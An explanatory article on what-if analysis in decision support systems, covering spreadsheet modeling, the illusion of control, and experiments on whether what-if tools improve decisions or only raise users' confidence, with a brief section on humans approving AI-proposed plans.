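# What-if analysis in decision support systems and the illusion of control

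## What-if analysis, and the difference between feeling in control and deciding well

What-if analysis means changing the inputs of a model and seeing what results it predicts. A shop owner does it by typing a higher price into a spreadsheet and looking at the profit cell. A factory planner does it by modeling the next quarter with one fewer production line. Both are using a decision support system, a computer system that helps a person decide by supplying data, a model or both, and leaves the decision to the person. Managers have had these systems since around 1970. Researchers still disagree about whether the systems improve decisions or mainly make people feel better about decisions they would have made anyway. In production-planning experiments of the 1980s and 1990s, users of what-if tools often became more confident without making better decisions.

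### How a what-if query works

A spreadsheet for one product might have four input cells: a price of $10, an expected volume of 1,000 units, a cost of $6 per unit and fixed costs of $3,000. A fifth cell calculates profit as (price − unit cost) × volume − fixed costs, which comes to $1,000. A what-if query is one change to the inputs together with its result.

| Query | Price | Volume | Predicted profit |
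|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | $10 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| What if the price goes up by a dollar? | $11 | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| What if demand falls by a fifth? | $10 | 800 | $200 |
| What if both happen? | $11 | 800 | $1,000 |

Price and volume look alike on the screen, but the owner controls only the price. Price is a decision variable, while volume is an assumption about the world that the owner can get wrong. Kellogg School of Management's *What If?*, an introduction to spreadsheet modeling, pairs each kind of input with a question: what if the manager adopts a different policy, and what if the original assumptions are inaccurate? Sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions while holding the policy fixed. Here it shows that a 20% fall in demand wipes out 80% of the profit.

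The last row of the table shows that raising the price to $11 pays only if volume drops by less than a fifth, but the spreadsheet has no information about how much it will drop. The volume is a typed number that doesn't change with the price, so the $2,000 in the second row assumes that the higher price won't reduce sales. The owner could add a formula linking volume to price, but would then have to guess how strongly customers react. In *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) imagined a widget company where a 5 percent price rise would really reduce sales by 6 percent, but a modeler enters 1 percent to impress lenders, and the spreadsheet calculates results just as quickly with either figure.

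What-if analysis is for decisions that no set procedure fully settles, where somebody has to supply judgment. Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992), in *A Review and Critique of DSS*, went through ten attributes that various writers had required of a decision support system and kept two: it supports decision makers rather than replacing them, and people use it for decisions of this kind. A simple inventory problem doesn't need what-if analysis, because a standard formula gives the amount of stock to order. Such a formula is a decision rule, which turns the available data into a recommended decision and which a computer can apply unattended.

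### Where the tools came from

John Little, who built marketing models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened *Models and Managers* (1970) by complaining that managers practically never used the models management scientists made for them. Little later called it a protest paper in *Comments on “Models and Managers”* (2004). In Little's experience, managers rejected models they did not understand and went back to very simple mental models, often thinking about one variable at a time. Little proposed a "decision calculus", a set of model-based procedures for processing data and judgments to help a manager decide. It had to be simple, robust (hard to get absurd answers from), easy to control, adaptive, complete on the important issues and easy to communicate with. "Easy to control" meant that users should know which inputs would produce a desired output, which is close to a description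 of what-if analysis.

Making a model complete meant using the manager's own estimate where nobody had measured how sales respond to advertising, so the answer on the screen could be partly based on the manager's own guess. Early trials of models that used such estimates had mixed results. Little counted two field experiments and one laboratory study in which the models improved decisions, against a set of laboratory experiments by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin in which people using them made worse decisions on average.

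The name came a year after Little's paper, from an article by Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton. Scott Morton had already tried the idea out on working managers. As Power recounts in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, marketing and production managers in that 1966 trial planned the production of laundry equipment together, using a computer screen and a light pen. Commercial packages followed in the late 1970s. Gerald Wagner, then at the University of Texas, told Power in *Thought Leader Interview* (2004) that the first of them began during a break in a 1975 seminar, when Wagner wrote the assumptions of a financial plan on the whiteboard as equations in English. A few weeks later a student came back with a prototype that could solve them. Wagner started a company in 1978 to sell the result, the Interactive Financial Planning System, or IFPS. A line of an IFPS model might read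 "variable cost = quantity * unit cost". Power (2001), in *DSS News*, credits planning languages like it with leading the way in what-if queries and in goal-seeking, where the user names the result and the program looks for the input that would produce it. (With demand at 800 units, a profit of $2,000 in the example above would take a price of $12.25.)

Dan Bricklin had the idea for the spreadsheet program VisiCalc in the spring of 1978, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of computing's future* (2012). He was a first-year student at Harvard Business School, watching a professor work through a business model in which changing one parameter meant recalculating every entry after it. Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc the next year. Mainframe programs could already print something that looked like a ledger, but Winograd's *The Spreadsheet* (1996) explains that VisiCalc added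 cells that could hold formulas drawing on other cells, so the user could change one number and watch everything that depended on it update.

Spreadsheets enormously reduced the work needed to answer a what-if question. An accountant in Cincinnati told Levy that when a client asked how a billing plan would look at 18 percent interest instead of 15, somebody used to redo the whole sheet by hand. Work that had taken twenty hours now took fifteen minutes. Levy thought the freedom to try things out charmed users more than the figures themselves did. Some users knew they were overdoing it, including an insurance executive who could not begin to count the hours spent on spreadsheets and called the habit "almost an obsession".

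With spreadsheets, asking a what-if question took almost no effort, but checking the assumptions behind the answer had, if anything, become harder. An IFPS model was a text that a non-programmer could read, with the assumptions written out. A spreadsheet shows results, and its formulas stay hidden until someone looks for them. Mitch Kapor, whose company made the best-selling spreadsheet of the mid-1980s, told Levy that someone looking at the final figures cannot know the rules behind them "unless somebody tells you". Wagner made much the same complaint about Excel twenty years later.

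### Four things to measure

To find out whether a what-if tool helps, an experimenter compares its users with people who do the same task unaided. The experimenter can record how much people explore, how long they take, how confident they are and how good their decisions are. Decision quality needs an outside measure such as cost, profit or accuracy, because people's ratings of their own decisions are another measure of their confidence.

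The four need not move together. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, reported all of them from an eight-week business game played by three-person teams of students. The teams with a decision support system made significantly more effective decisions than the teams without one. They also took longer at first, though the difference had gone after the third week. They reported looking at more alternatives and feeling more confident, but on both counts the gap was too small to rule out chance. Anyone who had measured only confidence would have found no clear benefit in a tool that seems to have had one. (Seems, because one section of a course had the system and another section did not, so other differences between the two classes could have played a part.)

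The spreadsheet above can also easily produce the opposite case, in which confidence rises but the quality of the decision doesn't. Suppose the owner already means to charge $11 because a competitor does. To be safe, the owner runs a dozen what-if queries, such as raising the unit cost to $6.50 or increasing the rent. Each time, $11 earns exactly $1,000 more than $10, because volume is fixed at 1,000 units and the costs cancel out of the comparison. The later queries seem informative and make the owner more confident in a price already chosen, but they add nothing to what the first one showed about which price is better. If volume at $11 would in fact drop to 700 units, the profit will be $500, half of what the old price would have earned at the expected volume.

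The problem there is calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who is right nine times out of ten when 90 percent sure is well calibrated. Greater confidence is fine if accuracy rises with it. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study to read in four parts and asked them questions about it as they went along. At the start their average confidence, 33 percent, was fairly close to their accuracy. With each part they grew more confident, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, and by the end more than 90 percent of them were overconfident. They had no model to experiment with and became overconfident just from reading more material.

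The planning horizon and outcome feedback both affect whether a user would notice a poor decision. The planning horizon is the number of future periods whose consequences a model shows. A price rise can look fine over one quarter but lose customers over two years. Outcome feedback shows the user how a decision turned out, or how an alternative would have turned out. The owner who charges $11 will see a year of sales at $11 but not what sales would have been at $10 that year, so a poor choice may look like a good one.

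### The illusion of control

In *The Illusion of Control*, the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) named the phenomenon and defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer proposed that people become unduly confident in situations of pure chance when those situations include features of skilled activity, such as competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. In one study, people cut cards against a competitor who acted either confident or nervous. In another, some people in a lottery chose their ticket and others did not. Clark and Wohl (2021) give the everyday examples that most people would rather pick their own lottery numbers than let the machine do it, and that most would hammer on an elevator's "door close" button even knowing it was disconnected. Later researchers have challenged the finding, and *The illusion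 of the illusion of control* (2015) cites four replication experiments by one such group as a reason to doubt how robust it is.

The term's meaning has also shifted. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?* collects definitions from gambling research that cover superstitious rituals and beliefs about winning strategies, which are quite different from a comparison between expected and actual odds. Langer's definition is the useful one for what-if tools because it specifies that an experimenter would have to show a gap between a person's expected and objective chances of success.

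The illusion of control also differs from plain overconfidence. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide overconfidence into overestimation (thinking one did better than one did), overplacement (thinking one did better than others) and overprecision (being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate). A person can be too certain about the length of the Nile without believing they control it. In an illusion of control, the excess confidence comes from the person's own involvement, such as having chosen the ticket or pressed the button. The owner with the dozen queries might have either problem. One way to tell would be to give a second owner a printout of the same twelve answers. If reading the printout produces as much confidence as typing the queries did, control has little to do with it, and the owners have drawn too much from repetitive information, much as Oskamp's readers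 did.

The owner does have some control, however, because the price of a product affects the profit, whereas the choice of a lottery ticket doesn't affect the odds. To call the owner's confidence an illusion in Langer's sense, one needs to know how much success the situation allowed.

Hogarth and Makridakis (1981) nevertheless gave business planners an early warning. Their review of the psychology of judgment, *Forecasting and Planning*, named four tendencies liable to cause serious errors in that work: the illusion of control, the accumulation of redundant information, the failure to look for disconfirming evidence, and overconfidence, which they listed separately from the illusion of control. They also pointed to many studies in which simple quantitative models had predicted better than people. Yet they recommended that planners make greater use of sensitivity analysis, which means asking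 more what-if questions. This advice is consistent with their warnings because a what-if question can be a search for disconfirming evidence. A query about the volume cell tests the assumption most likely to sink the plan, whereas the owner's twelve queries about costs only added redundant information, a difference that a count of queries would not show.

### When the plan comes from an AI

In all these cases, the person asking the question was also making the plan. An approver, by contrast, must accept or reject a plan that someone or something else has proposed. Suppose an AI system has drawn up the plan to charge $11, and before accepting it the approver asks, "What if demand falls by a fifth?" This is the same what-if query as before, though it is also called a counterfactual query when someone asks an AI about its own plan. The answer is that profit would be $1,000, no worse than today.

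The shop owner could click on the profit cell and see the formula. The approver has only a sentence, and may not know what calculation, if any, produced it. Perhaps the approver first suspected that customers would balk at $11, but now drops the objection. If the objection was sound, this is overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong, including when one's own first judgment was right. Do what-if questions help approvers reject bad plans, or do they only make approvers more confident in the plans they approve?

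## The view that what-if tools make people surer but not better

Most of the evidence that what-if tools raise confidence without improving decisions comes from experiments with a simulated factory. In the early 1990s Fred Davis, Jeffrey Kottemann and William Remus, who studied how people use business software, had people plan the factory's production with and without a what-if tool. They recorded what the plans cost and asked the planners whether the tool had helped.

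Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) were puzzled that what-if analysis was among the most widely used features of decision support systems when experiments had not shown that such systems reliably helped anyone. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* cited three experiments in which people with a system outperformed people without one (including the business game run by Sharda, Barr and McDonnell), two in which they did worse and two that found no difference. Davis and his coauthors suspected that users overestimated how much the tools helped them, although managers might have had good reasons for liking the tools that the experiments had missed. They suspected that the cause was Langer's illusion of control. Someone using a what-if model chooses and enters the inputs, and Langer had argued that this sort of active involvement makes people expect more success than they should.

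### The production-planning task

The player runs a factory over a series of periods and tries to keep its total cost low. Every period the player decides how many workers to employ and how many units to make. Orders then come in, in a quantity that the player can't control and doesn't know exactly beforehand, and the factory incurs a cost for the period. The workforce and any leftover stock carry over to the next period. Davis and Kottemann (1994), in *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*, calculated the cost of a period in dollars as

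64.3 × (old workforce − new workforce)² + 0.8 × (5.67 × workforce − production)² + 0.02 × (inventory + production − demand − 320)²

The 64.3 term is the cost of hiring people or laying them off. Each worker makes 5.67 units in normal hours, so 5.67 × workforce is the factory's normal output. The 0.8 term is the cost of overtime when the factory makes more than that, or of idle workers when it makes less. The 0.02 term is the cost of ending the period with more or less than the ideal stock of 320 units.

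Because each term is a square, large adjustments cost far more than small ones. Hiring ten workers costs $6,430. Hiring a hundred costs $643,000 if done all at once, but only $64,300 if spread over ten periods. A good player therefore changes the workforce gradually and lets the stock absorb most of the ups and downs in orders.

Zakaria, Al-Sagoff and Ali@Ibrahim, in *The reliability and factor analysis validity of a new instrument*, programmed a later version of the game in Excel. It used slightly different numbers and the same three kinds of cost, which they took from a 1960 book on production planning by Holt, Modigliani, Muth and Simon. Their players never saw the equations. In each period, a player could use the what-if tool to enter expected sales, a workforce and a production level, and the program would calculate a tentative cost. The player could then try other numbers, or press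 a button to use the current ones and move to the next period.

Suppose the factory has 400 workers and 320 units in stock, and the player expects orders for 2,500 units. In normal hours the workers will make 2,268 units, which is 232 too few. With Davis and Kottemann's cost formula, three what-if queries would give these answers:

| Query | Workforce | Production | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
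| What if the shortfall comes out of stock? | 400 | 2,268 | $1,076 |
| What if the workers make it up in overtime? | 400 | 2,500 | $43,059 |
| What if the factory hires enough people to match the orders? | 441 | 2,500 | $108,088 |

The cheapest of these plans keeps the workforce the same and uses no overtime, so the only cost comes from letting the stock drop from 320 units to 88, which is 0.02 × 232², or $1,076. This prediction depends on the player's guess about orders. If customers order 2,600 units, the factory ends the period 12 units short and the cost is $2,204, double the prediction but still a small fraction of what hiring 41 people would have cost.

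The tool would seem to be a great help here, because without it a player who has not seen the cost formula can find out that sudden hiring is expensive only by doing it.

### What the tool did for costs and for beliefs

Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, reported that a what-if tool improved performance for about half of the people who tried it and worsened it for the rest. All but one of the participants believed the tool had helped, and they kept believing this even when outcome feedback showed that they had done worse with it than without it.

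A useless tool would also produce a roughly even split. Anyone who plays the game twice will have one cheaper run, and if the tool makes no difference, that will be the run with the tool about half the time. So the 1991 result doesn't show that the tool helped one kind of person and hurt another. The beliefs are harder to explain by chance. If people had judged the tool by their own results, about half should have concluded that it was no use.

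Davis and Kottemann's 1994 paper has the more detailed numbers. In their first experiment, 45 working managers each planned 24 periods with the tool and 24 without it. Some had the tool first and others had it second, so that practice at the game would not favor either condition. The average total cost was $2.68 million with the tool and $2.87 million without it. That is a saving of about 7 percent, but it was not statistically significant, which means that chance could easily have produced a difference of that size. (It doesn't mean that the tool had no effect, since an experiment with 45 people can miss a modest one.)

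Managers still made expensive plans when they used the what-if tool. Their costs averaged about $112,000 per period with the tool, roughly the cost of hiring or laying off 42 workers at once, compared with $120,000 without it.

Of the 45 managers, 26 did better with the tool and 39 thought they had. If the tool had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 19 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. At least 13 of the 19 managers who did no better with the tool must have believed they had, since at most 26 of the 39 who thought so were right. Most managers also took longer with the tool.

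The managers were right to think the tool had some value, since the average cost was a little lower with it. But they misjudged how consistently it helped, which is easy to do in a game like this. A manager sees one total for the periods with the tool and another for the periods without it, and the two runs differ in other ways, such as how much practice the manager has had. An experimenter can use counterbalancing to cancel out the effect of practice across 45 people, but a single manager comparing two runs can't. The manager does know firsthand that the tool returned a result for every what-if question.

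Kottemann, Davis and Remus (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, also compared what-if analysis with unaided decision making in a production-planning task. According to a 1996 summary by Davis and colleagues, the tool had no significant effect on decision quality, but people rated it as significantly more effective than working unaided and took significantly longer when using it. That makes three studies, by overlapping teams and with the same kind of task, in which people overestimated how much the tool helped.

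However, these studies measured different things as confidence. A manager could believe that the tool had lowered the factory's costs and still doubt that the plan was good. According to Zakaria and colleagues, the people with the tool in the study by Kottemann and colleagues also said they were more confident of controlling demand. That is much closer to what Langer meant by an illusion of control, because the participants had no influence over how much customers ordered.

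But a person who expresses confidence about demand may only mean that it is predictable. Zakaria and colleagues wrote an eight-item questionnaire to measure the illusion of control in their version of the game, and tried it on 26 Malaysian MBA students. They recommended scoring only six items, because answers to these were consistent with each other. All six are about predicting sales, and only two mention control (one reads "I am in control, when it comes to predicting next period sales accurately"). Sales in their game weren't very hard to predict. Demand started at 2,500 units and rose by 100 each period, give or take a random amount of up to 200. A player who spotted the trend could always predict the next figure to within 200 units, or 8 percent at most, so high scores from that player would be reasonable. All 26 students had the what-if tool, so their answers also can't show whether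 it made anyone more confident.

### The decision rule that people passed over

In the managers' experiment, the what-if tool at worst wasted some time compared with working unaided. Davis and Kottemann's second experiment suggested that the harm might be greater, because people with the tool mostly failed to benefit from a much better aid. They gave 52 MBA students the what-if tool and, in each period, the advice of a simple decision rule.

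Such a rule is possible because the costs in the game are all squares. Calculus turns a sum of squares into a set of linear equations, so the best decision is a weighted sum of a few numbers that the player can look up, and nobody has to use any judgment. For the cost formula above, if orders hold steady at the expected level, keeping the total cost over a long run of periods as low as possible gives approximately these two equations:

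new workforce = old workforce + 0.32 × (demand ÷ 5.67 − old workforce) + 0.012 × (320 − inventory)

production = 5.67 × new workforce + 0.93 × (demand ÷ 5.67 − old workforce) + 0.075 × (320 − inventory)

(The rule that Davis and Kottemann offered the students may have used different weights or left some of these numbers out.)

Dividing demand by 5.67 gives the number of workers the factory would need to fill the orders in normal hours. The workforce equation closes about a third of the gap between that number and the current workforce, and adds roughly one worker for every 86 units missing from the stock. The production equation starts from the new workforce's normal output and adds a little overtime when the factory is short of people or stock.

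In the example above, with 400 workers and orders of 2,500, the factory needs 441 workers, so the gap is 41. The equations recommend hiring 13 people and making 2,380 units, and the stock falls to 200. Here is the cost for the period:

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring 13 workers | 64.3 × 13² | $10,867 |
| Overtime for 38 units | 0.8 × 38.29² | $1,173 |
| Stock 120 units below the ideal | 0.02 × 120² | $288 |
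| Total | | $12,328 |

Next period the factory is still short of people, so the equations give about ten more hires, then about eight, and so on. By the time the workforce and the stock have settled, the whole adjustment has cost around $34,000. Hiring all 41 people in the first period would have cost $108,088. Making no change costs about $59,000 over five periods because the stock shortage grows every period, though it looks cheapest at first.

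The students spent an average of $6.6 million. If they had copied the rule's recommendations, they would have spent $472,525, about one-fourteenth as much. Hiring or laying off a hundred workers at once could cost a student more than that in a single period. The students who saw no figures comparing their results with the rule's rated the rule and the what-if tool as about equally effective.

That rating is badly wrong, but it doesn't clearly show overconfidence. A student who rates two aids as equal may simply not know which is better. To find out, the student would have to follow the rule for a while and compare the costs, or work out why it recommends what it does. The recommendations can also look foolish at the time. A player who expects to need 441 workers and is advised to employ 413 could easily conclude that the rule sets the number too low, particularly since a what-if query will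 confirm that 413 workers can't fill the orders in normal hours.

Davis and Kottemann repeated the test with a larger group of 157 people in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* (1995). Participants could use the recommendations of a simple but powerful decision rule. Those who got no extra information about the rule underestimated how useful it was, and the rule vastly outperformed them. People used the rule more when the experimenters showed them how much better they would have done by following it, which suggests that they had lacked information and were not determined to ignore the rule.

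Together with the managers' experiment, these results show that the what-if tool's apparent usefulness depends a lot on what the experimenter compares it with. Saving 7 percent over unaided planning would be worthwhile in a real factory, but it hardly matters next to a rule that cuts costs to a fourteenth of what people with the tool spent. Many business decisions have no such rule. The factory has one because somebody wrote down its costs as an exact formula. A company that doesn't know its hiring costs, or can't put a number on them, has nothing to derive a rule from.

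### From believing in the tool to relying on it

Davis and his coauthors argued from these results that people keep using what-if tools because the tools seem to improve their performance, whether or not they do. Other research had found that people adopt software when they think it helps them perform better, and people who believe this of what-if analysis have no reason to look for anything else. Davis and colleagues warned in 1991 of "sustained but dysfunctional use of what-if analysis due to overconfidence". The 1996 paper added that people who overestimate what-if analysis are likely to use it to the exclusion of better tools, such as decision rules, and so unintentionally make their own decisions worse.

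This explains how a tool could be both popular and ineffective. It also explains why experience might not correct managers' confidence in it, since a manager who relies on what-if analysis never sees the results a decision rule would have produced. In the 1991 study, people still trusted the tool even though they could compare results from both conditions.

The experiments support some parts of this argument better than others. In all three comparisons with unaided planning, people believed in the tool more than their results justified. The evidence that belief leads to use came from studies of other software. Nobody showed that having a what-if tool made people neglect the decision rule. All 52 students in Davis and Kottemann's experiment had both the tool and the rule. Showing that the tool was responsible would require another group who had only the rule and followed it more closely.

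People might neglect quantitative decision rules even without what-if tools. They were reluctant to use simple quantitative models long before they had spreadsheets, and Davis and Kottemann wrote in 1995 that decision makers had "stubbornly resisted" decision rules that had been around for many years. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult a statistical equation that got 77 percent of the cases right. In three experiments, they tested the hypothesis that people were reluctant to use such equations partly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. That explanation doesn't depend on what-if tools. Having one might make the neglect worse by giving people another reason to trust their own plans,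 or it might add nothing to the effect of their confidence in their intuition.

### Typing the inputs or seeing the results

Even if the tool did make people more confident, the experiments didn't show which part of using it was responsible. Davis and colleagues considered two possibilities in 1996. One was the illusion of control, since people using a what-if tool have to think up scenarios and type them in, which is more work than deciding unaided. The other was that what users saw on the screen made them more confident. Psychologists had found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. A player who has looked at a dozen simulated outcomes, some of them good, may find success easier to imagine, and so expect it.

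They proposed an experiment to separate the two. Everyone would see a model of a business decision and its predicted result for a starting plan, then get the inputs for ten more scenarios. Some people would type these inputs into the computer and others would only read them. Within each group, some would see the model's predictions for the ten scenarios and some would not. Everyone would then say how confident they were about the decision, how involved they had felt and how easily they could imagine a good outcome. The researchers planned to recruit at least 60 business students.

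If people became more confident just from typing in numbers, without seeing any results, that would be good evidence for the illusion of control, because they would have learned nothing about which plan is best. If their added confidence came from seeing the results, the name "illusion of control" would be misleading, but the overconfidence would be just as much of a problem.

The experimenters would choose all ten scenarios, whereas a real user of a what-if tool decides what to ask. The design therefore leaves out choice, which was also on Langer's list of features and affects what a user can learn. Participants would be unable to seek out the weak point in a plan or avoid testing it.

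The earlier experiments can't fill this gap, because they measured time and belief more directly than how widely people explored. The managers took longer with the tool, but Davis and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether their confidence came from the extra time spent entering scenarios or from looking at the predictions. The time spent also doesn't show how different the scenarios were. With 400 workers and orders of 2,500, one manager might spend ten minutes asking about 440, 441 and 442 workers. Each of those plans costs over $100,000, and the manager would learn that 440 is slightly cheaper than 442. Another manager might spend the same ten minutes asking about 400, 413 and 441 workers, and learn that hiring 13 people costs about a ninth as much as hiring 41. Both would have taken longer than an unaided planner, and both might well say the tool had helped.

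## The view that what-if tools improve decisions

Besides the factory experiments, other researchers tested what-if tools in business games and marketing problems, where people with a tool often made significantly better decisions than people without one. In some of these experiments, the people with the tool felt no surer of their decisions, the reverse of what Davis and his coauthors had warned about.

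### Business games in the classroom

One of these was the business game that Sharda, Barr and McDonnell ran for *Decision Support System Effectiveness*. Affisco and Chanin (1990) describe the experiment in more detail in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems on the Effectiveness of Small Group Decisions – Revisited*. Students played *The Executive Game*, and some teams had a decision support system, a financial model that the experimenters built in IFPS, the planning language from Wagner's company. Those teams had higher net earnings over the eight quarters, and their profits varied less. Their lead in earnings took time to appear, so a single-session experiment could easily have missed it.

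The main weakness is that all the teams with the model came from one section of the course. If that section had stronger students or heard a useful hint about pricing, all of its teams would earn more, and this would look like a benefit from the model. A significance test treats the teams as separate cases, but the experimenters chose only once, when they picked the section that would get the model. To fix this, they would have needed to repeat the game in more sections rather than add teams to these two.

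Affisco and Chanin tried twice to repeat the result in another game, where a team makes about 35 decisions each quarter, again giving the tool to one section and not the other. *The Impact of Decision Support Systems on the Effectiveness of Small Group Decisions* (1989) reports the first attempt, in which twenty teams played for a year without a tool and half of them then received eight spreadsheets for the second year. The teams with the spreadsheets improved more than the others on three financial measures and less on four, and chance could explain all seven differences. They were no more confident than the other teams and considered no more alternatives. However, they had only about half an hour of computer time per session, and many students said they spent much of it on the mechanics of the software.

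For the second attempt, Affisco and Chanin cut the tool down to two spreadsheets for production decisions and let eight of sixteen teams use them from the start. The tool made no significant difference in the first year, but in the second year the teams with it had significantly lower manufacturing costs. The experimenters then questioned the teams without the tool, and two admitted that they had built their own spreadsheets outside class and kept quiet for fear of a penalty. Two of the teams with the tool had handed in the required printouts but made their decisions with pencil and paper.

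When Affisco and Chanin regrouped these four teams by what they had really done, the difference in manufacturing costs was no longer significant. The teams using spreadsheets still earned more in the second year relative to the cost of the goods they sold. (Regrouping creates a problem of its own, because a team that builds a spreadsheet nobody asked for is probably keener than one that doesn't.)

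### A tool that only answers questions

Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1996), in *The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system*, assigned 120 students to groups at random, so differences between classes can't explain the results. Each student managed two brands of an electronic product in a marketing simulation, against four competitors whose moves the experimenters had programmed. In each of four periods, the student set prices, advertising, production and the size of the sales force, with the goal of getting as large a market share as possible.

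A third of the students had no tool. The rest had a what-if tool that made no recommendations. A student typed in a plan, and the tool predicted sales, profit, brand awareness and the number of distributors. For half of these students the predictions were wrong by an average of 23 percent, which is close to the average error that other researchers had found for 24 statistical forecasting methods. For the other half the average error was 3 percent, because the experimenters wanted to see how much a very good model could help. Here are the averages over all four periods for market share, and over two questionnaires for confidence:

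| Tool | Market share | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 2.12 |
| What-if tool with 23% error | 20.9% | 1.93 |
| What-if tool with 3% error | 23.8% | 1.97 |

Students with the accurate tool clearly did better than those with the less accurate one. The benefit of the less accurate tool over no tool is less certain. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 percent of the time, and a strict test for comparing three groups requires 1.7 percent or less. Students with either tool also had extra information, such as graphs of how advertising affected brand awareness, so the what-if queries may not explain all of the improvement.

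Users of the more accurate tool did better because its answers were better, not because they asked more questions. In the first period they ran about 15 queries each, compared with 20 for users of the less accurate tool, but they already had a larger market share (23 percent against 21).

None of this made the students more confident. The group without a tool had the highest average confidence score, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Users of the two tools rated them about equally useful, though one was far more accurate. Van Bruggen and colleagues pointed out that each student had seen only one tool and had nothing to compare it with.

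The planning horizon may explain why a what-if tool helped here when a similar one barely helped the factory managers, since the cheapest factory plan for a single period could be expensive over several. Another possible reason is that the factory task had a few large mistakes to avoid, whereas the marketing students had to balance many decisions at once, which is hard to do in one's head.

### Models built on the user's own estimates

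The students in the marketing simulation didn't have to supply the model's assumptions, but managers using Little's decision calculus must estimate how the market responds wherever nobody has measured it. Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1979), in *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models*, warned that the quality of these estimates may substantially affect the resulting decisions. They had people set an advertising budget over several periods with ADBUDG, a model Little designed for this purpose. People made better decisions before they had the model than with it, and using it didn't improve their estimates of how the market worked.

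Three years later, Shelby McIntyre got the opposite result with 96 people in *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models* (1982). Participants who had a decision calculus model made higher profits, and their profits varied less from period to period.

Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2001) summarized both experiments in *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations*. One notable difference is that advertising carried over in the experiment by Chakravarti and colleagues, but not in McIntyre's. Carryover means that an advertisement in one period continues to produce sales in later ones.

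Carry-over makes it much harder to estimate what advertising achieves. Suppose $1,000 of advertising sells 10 extra units in the month it runs, 5 in the next month, and half the previous month's number in each month after that, for a total of 20. If each unit earns $80 before the cost of advertising, the $1,000 brings in $1,600. A manager who looks only at the current month will enter 10 units, and the model will calculate that the advertising brings in only $800. Every what-if query about a bigger budget will then show a loss on the extra spending, so the manager will cut profitable advertising that they might have left alone without the model.

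The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so carry-over may not be the whole explanation. Lilien and colleagues thought the simulated market in the 1979 experiment might have been too complicated.

In McIntyre's experiment, people who had the model felt more confident than those who didn't. They also made more money, so the extra confidence was reasonable. They were no more likely than the others to think their profits were close to the best possible.

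Results from real companies also favor the tools. McIntyre had used a version of CALLPLAN, a program that uses estimates of how customers respond to sales effort to divide that effort among them. In 1977 Fudge and Lodish reported a field test of CALLPLAN with United Airlines air cargo salespeople. According to Lilien and colleagues, after six months the salespeople with the program sold 8 percent more on average than those without it. The drug company Syntex used the same approach to decide on a much larger sales force and credited it with a continuing gain of $25 million a year, also about 8 percent. Syntex had no control group, however, so its estimate is weaker evidence than the field test.

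### Better decisions that did not feel better

The Syntex problem later became part of a laboratory experiment. In *DSS effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2004) found that people with a good model made better decisions than people with only Excel, but did not necessarily rate their decisions any higher. Their 2001 working paper gives the full results.

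The participants were 112 MBA students working in pairs, and each pair worked on two real cases. In one, they advised ABB Electric, a maker of transformers, on which 20 of its 88 customers should get extra marketing. The company had always pursued its largest customers. A consultant had suggested targeting those almost evenly split between ABB and a competitor, because extra effort could decide which supplier they chose. The model calculated how likely each customer was to buy from each supplier. In the other case, the pairs decided how many salespeople Syntex should employ and which of its seven products those salespeople should sell. The model predicted the profit from any plan and could search for the most profitable one.

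Pairs were randomly assigned to have the model for both cases, one of them or neither. All the pairs had the same data in Excel, so even those without the model could have set up what-if queries. This made the experiment a harder test of the model than a comparison with pencil and paper would have been.

| | ABB, added sales | Syntex, profit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's existing approach | $4.9 million | $241.1 million |
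| Pairs with Excel only | $3.2 million | $252.9 million |
| Pairs with the model | $5.1 million | $267.6 million |
| Best possible plan | $6.9 million | $276.4 million |

At Syntex, pairs with only Excel closed about a third of the gap between the company's existing plan and the best one, while pairs with the model closed three-quarters of it. At ABB, the model's users gained 57 percent more than the Excel users, but only 3 percent more than ABB would have gained by sticking to its largest customers. The Excel users had replaced more than half of those large customers with smaller ones, yet their lists contained hardly any more undecided customers than the old list did. They had followed the consultant's advice to look beyond size but could not tell which customers it applied to.

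The scoring somewhat favored the models. The researchers calculated the profit from each Syntex plan with the same estimates that the model used, so a pair that copied the model's best plan was certain to get the top score. But Syntex's results over the following three years closely matched those estimates.

The pairs' satisfaction with their decisions only sometimes matched their results. On a five-point scale that included confidence that the decision would work out well, satisfaction at Syntex rose from 2.91 without the model to 3.39 with it. At ABB it went from 3.86 to 4.01, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the benefit over Excel was large. In the factory experiments, by contrast, people had believed in a benefit that was small or absent.

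Outside judges did no better at recognizing the good decisions. The researchers gave the pairs' recommendations and written reasons to three senior professors, without telling them who had used a model. The professors gave similar scores to pairs with and without a model. The best predictor of a high score was the length of the written explanation. Lilien and colleagues compared the professors to top managers, who also have to judge a recommendation without seeing how somebody arrived at it.

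### Answering queries and recommending decisions

With a tool that only answers what-if queries, users have to think of the plans themselves, so they find a good one only if they happen to try it. A tool that recommends or optimizes searches for plans itself. The difference matters most when there are many possible plans. At Syntex, allowing just ten staffing levels for each of the seven products gives ten million combinations. Nobody could type in more than a tiny fraction of them, but an optimization program can find the best one if the estimates behind it are right.

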